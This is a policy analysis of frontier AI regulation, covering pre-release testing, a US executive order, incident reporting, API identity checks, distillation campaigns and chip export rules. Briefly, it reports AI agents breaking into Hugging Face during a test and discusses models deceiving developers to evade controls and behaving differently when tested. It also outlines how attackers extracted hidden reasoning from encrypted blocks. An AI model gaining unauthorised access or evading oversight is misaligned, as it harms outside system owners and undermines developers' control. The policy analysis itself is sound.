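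Developers already test their own models for dangerous abilities, and both the AI Act and California's SB 53 build on this practice. Under SB 53, a large developer decides in its framework which abilities to test for and what result would count as dangerous. It must publish a summary of the results and say how far outside evaluators took part, but it is not required to involve any.

Outside testers can find problems that the developer missed or did not want to find. Giving them access takes staff time, may delay a release and creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about many companies' models could attract attackers. Testers can avoid much of this risk by working on the developer's own servers, where they can query the model and switch off its safeguards without taking a copy.

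The Commission has the clearest legal right to test models. It can evaluate a model when the provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model through an API or to its source code.

UK AISI depends on goodwill for early access to models, and recent events show that this access can be withheld. Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, citing Politico, reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own country's systems before partners received the models. Anthropic did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that the institute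 still had early access to some leading models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

The request had much the same effect as an export restriction, even though there was no licence requirement or published rule. A law giving AISI a right of access would help only partly. Britain could keep an untested model off its market, but it couldn't compel an American company to hand over a model it wasn't yet offering in Britain.

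### The American pre-release review

None of the four laws makes a developer wait for official approval before release. The federal government's alternative is Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. It sets up a voluntary review in four steps:

1. Officials develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities.
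2. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies.
3. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that companies running critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

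Under the order, the 30 days run before release to the trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. Several summaries instead describe the period as running before public release. Officials had earlier considered a 90-day window, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026). Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules.

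The review covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service also points out that a voluntary scheme misses any developer that declines to take part, and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks.

The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Representative Don Beyer, who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, complained that the order left release decisions to the companies, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). Ten days after the order was signed, the government used export controls to cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models.

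OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, initially to a small group of partners at the government's request. It had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities beforehand, and it shared the partners' names with officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" on social media and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

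The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the review is voluntary in name only. It contends that the classified standards, the government's role in choosing early users, the order against Anthropic and the approval of GPT-5.6 together amount to licensing, though no single step does. OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. The BIS head's remark in July about having "tools at our disposal" supports this reading.

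The administration can reasonably point out that no rule punishes a company for refusing the review, that OpenAI described a request rather than a command, and that the restricted launch lasted only 12 days. The Center for American Progress also goes too far in calling the order against Anthropic a stark contradiction of the June executive order. The executive order's disclaimer limits what one section authorises, but another section preserves agencies' existing statutory powers, and Commerce claimed to be using one of them.

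The review is legally voluntary, but in practice a developer has little freedom to refuse it, and taking part may not protect the developer either. HSF Kramer writes that Anthropic had given the government a preview of its model and worked with officials to reduce the risks before the export order arrived. The developers of GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 had many of the burdens of a licensing system without its protections. A company with a licence knows that it may release its product, and a company refused one usually learns why and can appeal.

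### What the government has published since

Officials finished the framework for the review by the order's 1 August deadline, but the White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September, and the government does not appear to have published it since.

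The regulator needs to keep the tests secret, but it can publish the timetable, the agency in charge and the way to challenge a decision. Secrecy also favours the largest companies. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the government largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the framework, and that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wants the framework published.

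The White House has been more open about a second voluntary scheme. On 29 September the president and six technology companies signed a one-page accord. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, set up an internal team to check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor or testing method.

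CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that the companies and officials agreed to on 3 December. The companies are to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026. They aim to hold the first board committee meetings by 31 January 2027, and committed to having minimum standards for internal controls in place by the same day.

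The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) observes. But the Federal Trade Commission might still treat a broken public promise as deception, which gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible. The commission is already investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices.

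### Incidents, pauses and withdrawal

Tests before release can't cover everything that hundreds of millions of users will try. From incident reports, the regulator can learn what the tests missed and warn other developers whose models may have the same fault. Reporting is a small burden for a careful company, but it may expose the company to lawsuits, so the company needs some assurance of confidentiality. California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish anonymised totals each year from 2027.

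The definition of an incident matters more than the deadlines in the table. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, they caused no known injuries and far less than the $1 billion of damage in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The break-in might have counted under SB 53 only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A better definition would include any case in which a model gains access to outside systems without permission, because near misses are the most useful incidents to report, since they come before anyone has been hurt.

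To act on a report, a regulator may need to stop a model's use. The Commission's power over withdrawals and recalls covers only supply to the market, so a developer could comply and keep using the model internally, where some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened. None of the three state laws seems to let a regulator order a pause. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but the governor vetoed it.

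Suddenly withdrawing a model hurts customers, as the June order did. A developer can limit the damage by keeping an earlier version ready, and the regulator can limit it by ordering the narrowest pause that works. For example, the regulator might stop the model from running code on outside systems but let customers keep using it to edit documents. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to grant a temporary power of this kind, subject to disclosure and judicial review. It describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these problems.

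### Audit, testing or a licence

Legislators can combine these requirements into three broad designs, which differ mainly in who decides that a model is safe enough.

Under disclosure and audit, the developer makes its own decisions, but the law requires it to publish its reasoning and keep its promises. The developer understands its model better than any official does, and it can change its methods as soon as it learns something new. Researchers and rivals can compare the published frameworks, employees can point out broken promises, and no release has to wait for an official's approval. Akerman notes that California and New York still have no clear way to verify that a company follows its own framework. Illinois's auditors will fill that gap. SB 315 requires that they have access to what they need, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and sets rules for reporting and publishing their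 findings.

An audit compares a company's conduct with its own framework. A developer that promises one easy test and runs it will pass, while one that promises 20 difficult tests and skips two will be in violation. Developers therefore benefit from promising less, unless the regulator sets a minimum that every framework must meet. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

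Mandatory testing examines the model itself, with the same tests for every developer. Government testers can use classified knowledge about weapons that private auditors don't have. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a detailed version, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. The bill, which has not become law, would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them, or face fines of at least $1 million a day.

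Tests can miss dangers, and a model may behave better if it detects a test. A regulator also needs enough testers. If six developers each released a major model every two months, there would be 36 models a year. If each took 30 days to test, officials would be testing an average of about three at a time, and more when several companies launched together.

The licensing proposal goes back to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). The paper argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly in training, that a developer can't reliably prevent misuse of a released model, and that the abilities then spread quickly. It called for safety standards, for registration and reporting to show regulators what developers were doing, and for a way to enforce the standards. One option was to require a licence to deploy frontier models, and potentially to develop them.

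A licence puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to take the risk, which makes sense when a mistake can't be undone. It also covers dangers that arise before release, such as theft or a model escaping its developer's control during a test. The usual objection is that licensing protects large companies from competition, and the paper by Anderljung and colleagues was more open to this objection because several contributors worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The paper itself warned against stifling innovation and said that its definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a law. Hawley and Blumenthal also proposed a licensing system in 2023, two years before they turned to mandatory testing.

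A licence to train has a more basic problem, because there is no model to examine yet. Officials could judge only how well the developer would guard the weights, how it would contain the model during tests, and what it would do if the model turned out to be dangerous. These questions matter, but a regulator can ask them when it receives notice of a training run, and can order improvements to weak security without deciding whether the model should exist.

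Of these options for release, mandatory testing with a right for the regulator to object is best for frontier models, and disclosure with audits is enough for the rest. As with open weights, the developer could release the model after 30 days unless the regulator found a specific, severe danger that the developer had to fix first. The export licensing authority should receive the same test results, so that a developer applying to send the weights abroad doesn't have to repeat the tests.

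## Requirements for API access

A developer that sells access to its model through an API can monitor who uses the model and for what, and can cut customers off, long after release. A regulator can legally require developers to do both.

### What the provider can see

The provider knows the name and payment details a customer gave, the IP address each request came from, the number of requests the customer sends, and the text of every request and answer.

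Some of this information does not reliably identify the user. A payment card shows who pays, which may not be who reads the answers. An internet address shows only the last computer that the request passed through. If a customer has built an app on the model, the provider may see only that company and not the app's users, even if there are a million of them. The content of the requests is harder to fake, because a customer who wants a useful answer has to ask something close to the real question, but reading it intrudes on privacy more than collecting the other information does.

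### Identity checks

A provider checks an individual customer's identity document, or a company's registration, owners and stated purpose, as banks already do. The Commerce Department proposed similar checks for cloud computing, with an exemption for providers that had an approved programme against abuse (Steptoe, 2024). For models, the checks could be stricter where the risk is higher. A student who spends $10 a month would give a card number, while a company that spends $10,000 or wants the most capable model would have to name its owners.

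People evade identity checks by using false or borrowed identities and applying through whichever route is easiest. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), fraudulent accounts most often came through the company's programmes for education, security research and start-ups. Other people steal an account that has already passed the checks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole an API key, the secret string that identifies a paying customer, from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others. A stricter identity check would not have caught them, because the account belonged to an honest company.

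Identity checks also leave providers with copies of passports, which are a target for thieves. A dissident or a journalist may go without the model rather than identify themselves, and a small developer who has to wait a week for approval will probably try a competitor, perhaps a foreign one.

### Location, nationality and ownership

Governments and providers use three tests to decide which foreigners to exclude. A location test is based on where the user is, a nationality test on which passport the user holds, and an ownership test on who controls the company that has the account.

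Suppose a Chinese group owns a company in Singapore that has an account with an American provider. One of the company's engineers is a French citizen who works in California and has no green card. The table shows what happens to her and three other people under four possible rules.

| Rule | French engineer in California, Chinese-owned employer | Chinese colleague in Singapore, same employer | Chinese engineer in California, American employer | French banker visiting Shanghai, French employer |
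|---|---|---|---|---|
| No use from China | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| No Chinese citizens | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| No foreign persons, as in the June 2026 order | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| No Chinese-owned companies | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |

The French engineer passes the first two tests, although everything she learns may go to the Chinese group. The ownership test blocks her only when she uses her employer's account. If she opens a personal account and pastes the answers into a company document, only the ban on all foreigners, of the tests in the table, would block her.

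Anthropic combines location and ownership. It doesn't offer commercial access in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere.

A user's location is the easiest criterion to check, since the provider already has the internet address. It is also the easiest to fake, because a virtual private network (VPN) sends the user's traffic through another country. Ownership matters more when the worry is that a government can order a company to hand over what it has learned. But checking ownership requires company records, and investors can avoid a 50 per cent test by holding 49 per cent or investing through a chain of funds. The test would also catch firms that few people think of as Chinese, such as Volvo Cars, which is majority-owned by the Chinese group Geely.

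Nationality is the most intrusive test and the weakest predictor of what someone will do with a model's answers. Few providers can apply it yet, as the June 2026 order to Anthropic showed. A regulator would do better to apply the location test to all accounts and the ownership test to companies, and to use the nationality test only for the few kinds of technical information where export law already depends on it.

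### Tiers of access and fine-tuning

A provider can also offer different versions of a model to different users, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model, with the right tools, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company gave the strongest cyber tools only to selected users and prepared a more restricted version for everyone else, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

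Tiered access lets vetted defenders use an ability that would be dangerous in a public product. However, an employee of a vetted organisation can misuse its account, or a thief can take it over. For users outside the top tier, OpenAI warned that the broad version's safeguards might block legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user may be able to review a flagged action, but a task running through the API stops.

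Vetting favours large organisations that officials already know. An independent researcher in Nairobi may be as good at finding flaws as a team at an American bank, but is less likely to be approved. If the law uses tiered access, it should make providers publish their criteria, answer applications by a deadline and explain refusals.

Fine-tuning needs its own rules because a customer can use it to remove a model's safeguards, as the cheap experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo showed. The provider can scan the customer's training examples and then test the tuned model for dangerous abilities before making it available. Testing matters more, since a scan can miss harmful material scattered among thousands of harmless examples. Testing is also better for privacy. A hospital that tunes a model on patients' records has good reason to object to the provider's staff reading them, but much less reason to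 object to an automated test of the tuned model.

### Monitoring and logs

Monitoring means looking for patterns that no single request reveals. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, heavy use of cheap subscriptions, and personal accounts with the traffic of a large company.

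A provider can only find such patterns if it keeps records. Anthropic traced some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek through metadata, the technical details that accompany a request. Metadata is less sensitive than the text, so a regulator could require providers to keep it for longer. For example, they might keep metadata for a year and the text of requests and answers for 30 days, or longer if they have flagged the account. If providers had to keep all text for years, they would lose some of their best customers, since law firms and hospitals can't leave confidential information on someone else's server for that long. A careful attacker could still wait out these periods or spread the work over many accounts.

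### How many honest customers a rule would stop

Every screening rule makes mistakes, and because nearly all customers are honest, even a low error rate affects many of them. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, 1,000 of which belong to people it should refuse. Its rule catches 90 per cent of those 1,000 accounts and wrongly stops 1 per cent of the honest ones (the false-positive rate).

- Accounts rightly stopped: 0.90 × 1,000 = 900
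- Accounts wrongly stopped: 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990

Of the 10,890 customers the check stops, about 92 per cent have done nothing wrong. If each case takes half an hour to review, the total is about 5,400 hours, or three people's work for a year. If half of the honest customers leave instead of appealing, the provider loses about 5,000 of them to stop 900 others.

Running the check every month makes this worse. If the errors were independent, about 11 per cent of honest customers would be stopped at least once a year. In practice, the same unusual but honest customers would probably be stopped repeatedly.

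The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic puts the false-positive rate of its newest safeguard against distillation below 0.1 per cent. At exactly 0.1 per cent, the rule in the example would wrongly stop 999 accounts, still slightly more than it would rightly stop. If the rate applied to each request rather than to each account, a customer who sent 1,000 requests would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. A regulator that sets a maximum error rate should therefore specify whether it applies to accounts or requests, and require a quick human review before a provider permanently closes an account.

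### Resellers

Many customers reach a model through a cloud company such as Amazon or an aggregator such as OpenRouter, without dealing with the developer. The NSA, CISA and FBI warn that some aggregators automatically hide details about the user, and that a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations" sells access to people in countries the developers don't serve. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, replaced accounts when Anthropic banned them, and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

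A regulator can require authorised resellers to run the same checks as the developer and keep the results. Resellers needn't give the developer their customer lists, which it could use to poach customers. They could instead give each customer a permanent code, so that the developer can spot suspicious patterns and ask the reseller to investigate. This won't stop a proxy that operates illegally from abroad, but it will make its traffic harder to hide. Small resellers will feel the expense most, and customers will lose some anonymity.

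### Distillation as an export problem

A government could refuse a licence to export a model's weights to a developer in Beijing, but the developer could still collect millions of the model's answers through the API and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. If the developer then published its own model's weights, anyone could use the capabilities it had gained. Collecting ordinary answers for this purpose breaks the provider's terms of use but probably not export law, because an essay or a working spreadsheet isn't controlled technology.

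The developers have made detailed accusations since February 2026. The table gives the figures from Anthropic's February post, Anthropic's September report, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The September figures are taken from Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, and the OpenAI figures from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

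| Accuser and date | Accused | Requests | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | Over 13 million | About 24,000 for the three companies together |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | (same total) |
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | (same total) |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | Over 151 million from May to July, nearly 3 million on the busiest day | Over 3,500 |
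| Anthropic, September | Moonshot AI | Almost 300,000 in ten days, out of more than 23 million | 5,380 in those ten days |
| OpenAI, September | People linked to Moonshot AI, possibly with others | 16,000 attempts to extract hidden reasoning in July | Over 4,000 |

Limiting how many requests each account can send isn't enough. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign averaged roughly 850 requests a day per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock, which a simple cap would stop. But the Moonshot accounts averaged fewer than six a day, about as many as an ordinary person might send.

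According to CyberScoop, Anthropic claims that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded their customers' questions to Claude and passed off its answers as their own. If so, people who thought they were using a Chinese chatbot had their data sent to an American company without agreeing to it. Such distillation traffic is very hard to recognise by its content because the questions come from real users.

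### How good the evidence is

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for tighter chip controls. Anthropic says that in February it identified the three laboratories with high confidence from internet addresses, metadata and infrastructure, and that other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms. OpenAI was more cautious about the activity in July and wasn't sure that all the operators belonged to one group. Moonshot denied in July making Kimi K3 by distillation.

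The best outside support is technical. In early July, independent researchers tested OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and recovered hidden reasoning, the working a model does before it answers. OpenAI had been giving customers this reasoning as an encrypted block, which they sent back with each request so that the company didn't have to store it. The researchers gave a strong model's block to a weaker model, which wrote it out in plain text. OpenAI confirmed the weakness, according to Tom's Hardware. The test proves that the method worked, but not who else used it.

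In their joint September advisory, three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, name six Chinese companies, call distillation the core of their development strategy and say the Chinese government was probably aware of it. But some of the details are careless. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 the following month. They also list GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot used, although OpenAI had published its weights for anyone to use.

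The advisory also states that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot would have had little time to do this, because the June order meant Fable 5 had been available for less than three weeks in total when Kimi K3 launched. But it is possible, since Anthropic reports that MiniMax once redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

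It is much less clear how far distillation explains the quality of Chinese models. If each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report held 2,000 tokens, they would total 300 million tokens, one fifty-thousandth of the roughly 15 trillion used to train its V3 model. A small number of well-chosen examples can still teach a model a useful skill, so this small share doesn't show that distillation was unimportant to DeepSeek. Several Chinese companies probably did use distillation on a large scale, but it remains unproven that they couldn't have built good models without it.

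### The countermeasures

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) estimates from early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers harvested by 90 to 99 per cent. The estimate is based on the number of reasoning tokens they extracted, according to The Straits Times, so it is weak evidence of how many final answers they can still collect. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts.

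OpenAI followed on 20 November with *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which reports that automated attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier request in 54.0 per cent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra with its new safeguards. At those rates, 16,000 attempts would succeed about 8,600 times against the older model and 32 times against the newer one. OpenAI designed and ran this test itself, and real attackers may find methods that it didn't try.

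Hiding the reasoning may also protect less than the companies hope. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two copies of a student model, one on a stronger model's exact reasoning and the other on what an ordinary user sees. The copy trained on the exact reasoning usually did better at the start, but after further training it led only with the most computing power tested and fell behind with less.

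NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers. A regulator should be wary of this because a wrongly suspected engineer would get slightly worse answers without knowing it and might build something with them, while a customer who is wrongly blocked can at least complain. Providers can reasonably keep such methods secret from attackers, but they should withhold information or refuse requests before they give a customer deliberately worsened answers.

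The most useful legal duty would be to report large distillation campaigns to the regulator within days and to share their technical signs with other providers and cloud companies. The law should specify what providers may share, because competitors that exchange information about customers may otherwise breach privacy or competition law. Even then, a laboratory could buy records of conversations from third parties. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this route as hard to block and reports that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

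### When the answer itself is controlled

A single answer from a model can also raise an export control problem, even if nobody uses it for training. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* (December 2025) makes this argument from the EAR and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for weapons.

ITAR, like the EAR, controls information needed to make or use a listed item, so a missile drawing is subject to the same controls whether an engineer or a model produced it. The Law Reform Institute, working with a specialist in ITAR classification, asked models from four leading American developers plain questions, without trying to bypass their safeguards. Every model produced information that was probably ITAR-controlled in at least one weapon category.

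According to the article, a user in China is the recipient of the information, so the exporter is most plausibly the company that runs the model and decides who may use it. Civil liability for export violations doesn't depend on intent, so the company might be liable even if the user tricked the model.

Export rules mostly exempt information that is already public. Just Security argues that a model's answers may fall outside this exemption because a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published, ITAR recognises only certain channels of publication, and an answer to one person isn't a publication. The legal status of an answer also depends on the reader's nationality and location. The same paragraph might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export to a South African in the United States, and be forbidden to a Russian in Russia. A model can't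 verify any of this while it writes. But if providers blocked every topic on the control lists, their models would be much less useful to engineers and students.

It is fair to object that nobody built anything from the answers in the test, and that a wrong drawing isn't necessary to build a missile. These objections weaken the test more than the argument, since models are improving and a user can report a failure and ask again. Free speech is another difficulty in the United States. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, think the First Amendment may protect model outputs to some degree. A rule that made providers suppress whole subjects would be much easier to challenge in court than one limited to detailed instructions for particular weapons.

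Wide controls on information can make people less safe. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) argues that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the danger. This might happen at an AI company, where experts have to read a model's answers about pathogens to find out whether they are dangerous. If one of the experts is foreign, showing her the answers could itself require a licence. For staff, Just Security recommends the technology control plans that universities and defence companies already use, with logs, training and limits on who may see what.

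It also accepts that no provider can block every answer containing controlled information, and it asks agencies to concentrate on the most sensitive technologies and to consider what foreign models can already produce. A regulator could do this by publishing a short list of subjects, such as missile guidance. It would not punish providers for an occasional leak on those subjects if they tested their models on them, filtered the answers and reported failures. For everything else on the control lists, providers would be liable only if they knew that a particular customer was collecting controlled information and kept serving that customer.

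## Connecting model controls to export controls on chips and computing power

A company that can't get a foreign model's weights or keep an API account open can still train its own model if it has enough computing power. The United States tries to limit this by controlling exports of advanced chips.

### From China to the whole world

The US rule of 7 October 2022 required licences to send China advanced chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them. Chinese companies then obtained restricted items through other countries, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restricted weaker chips as well and extended the licence requirement to more countries, including Vietnam and Saudi Arabia. It also covered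 companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, so selling the chips to a Chinese company's German subsidiary requires a licence. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the headquarters and parent-company test still applied.

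BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) gives the main limit as a TPP of 4,800. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 is also controlled if it has high performance for its area. Without this second test, a designer could split one powerful chip into several smaller ones and sell them together.

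The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended the licence requirement worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers (Mondaq, *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, 2025).

| Destination | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|
| 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom | Unlimited, unless the buyer's parent company was in an arms-embargoed country or Macau |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | Presumption of denial |
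| All other countries | A licence or an exception, with a default cap of 790 million TPP per country |

The cap equalled about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A country could up to double it by making security commitments to the American government. Orders totalling up to 26.9 million TPP per recipient per year, or 1,700 H100s, didn't need a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Large cloud companies could get a single authorisation to build data centres in most of the world, but they had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries.

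The caps made some sense, because a chip in any country can be resold or rented to someone in China. But they restricted many countries that had done nothing wrong, such as Poland and India. In May 2025 BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", as quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, and stopped enforcing it before companies had to comply. According to Pillsbury, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, later found that the instruction not to enforce was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That act requires agencies to send their rules to Congress, and BIS had not sent the instruction.

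The older controls on China stayed in force. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, under set conditions, instead of refusing them by default. A month later the government circulated a draft replacement for the Diffusion Rule that based licensing tiers on a buyer's planned computing capacity, but it soon withdrew the draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

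### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule and replaced it with a rule on renting chips. The new rule applied at once because it is an interim final rule, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers covered chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5 (the countries under a US arms embargo). The threshold is access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", the sum of the chips' TPP. Subsidiaries count if their ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. Under the EAR, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable,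 so a seller can't avoid the rule by not asking.

An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting the chips between buildings, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work over a network as a single pool. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators consider separating the computers that serve Chinese-owned customers from the rest. The threshold seems to apply to all restricted customers combined. If so, ten Chinese start-ups renting 80 H100s each in one data centre would exceed it, while one Chinese company renting 700 from each of five unconnected operators would not. That company would struggle to use all 3,500 chips for one training run, since it would have to connect the sites, but it could easily use them for separate experiments or to answer customers' questions.

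The rule also covers chips whose use changes after delivery. Suppose a Norwegian data centre buys 2,000 H100s for local customers, then loses its largest customer and rents 1,000 of the chips to a Chinese games company. BIS treats this change as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a licence even if it never imported anything itself. Companies that ship chips without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

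Data centres that already provide this much computing power to restricted customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that BIS doesn't say which existing prohibition such a licence would lift. The threat is still serious for an operator that has to buy new chips every few years, but much less so for one that already has all the chips it wants.

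BIS made one exception, for "commercial recommender systems". A Chinese shopping app can rent any number of chips to rank products for its users if the data centre provides the computing power only for that purpose and the exporter reports the arrangement. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. The exception spares a large and mostly harmless business, but the same chips can train a language model, and BIS will have trouble telling from a report whether someone is using them that way.

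### The added countries and the Emirates

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips for any use to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher. Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while its Malaysian competitor needs one. BIS can punish the American company more easily, but the exemption also favours American business, and the competitor may look for chips from China.

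Holland & Knight lists the United Arab Emirates as a sixth destination, while the other law firms list five. The difference probably comes from an earlier licence requirement that the November rule most likely restates. In July 2026 BIS moved the Emirates into a group of favoured countries but still required a licence for advanced chips, except for approved recipients, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026). BIS (2026) described the approved recipients as the Emirati government and selected companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and, for 270 days, the Emirati company G42. A private Emirati company without approval needed a licence before November and still needs one.

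Law firms also differ on which data centres the control covers. Several write that it applies to data centres anywhere in the world, while Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes it as covering only those outside the United States. Milbank's version fits the EAR's definitions better. A licence is required for an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country, and a chip that stays in Virginia involves none of these. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 1,000 chips in Virginia without triggering the rule, though not in Norway. American authorities can inspect a data centre in Virginia, which makes the gap less alarming, but closing it would require identity checks by American cloud providers.

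### What 758 chips can do

Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. About 758 H100s would therefore reach the threshold, as would about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

Training usually relies on 16-bit operations, which the H100 performs about half as fast as 8-bit ones, and it rarely reaches a chip's top speed. At 40 per cent of its top 16-bit speed, each H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and 758 of them perform about 3 × 10^17.

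| Work | Operations | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One 90-day rental | 2.3 × 10^24 | 90 days |
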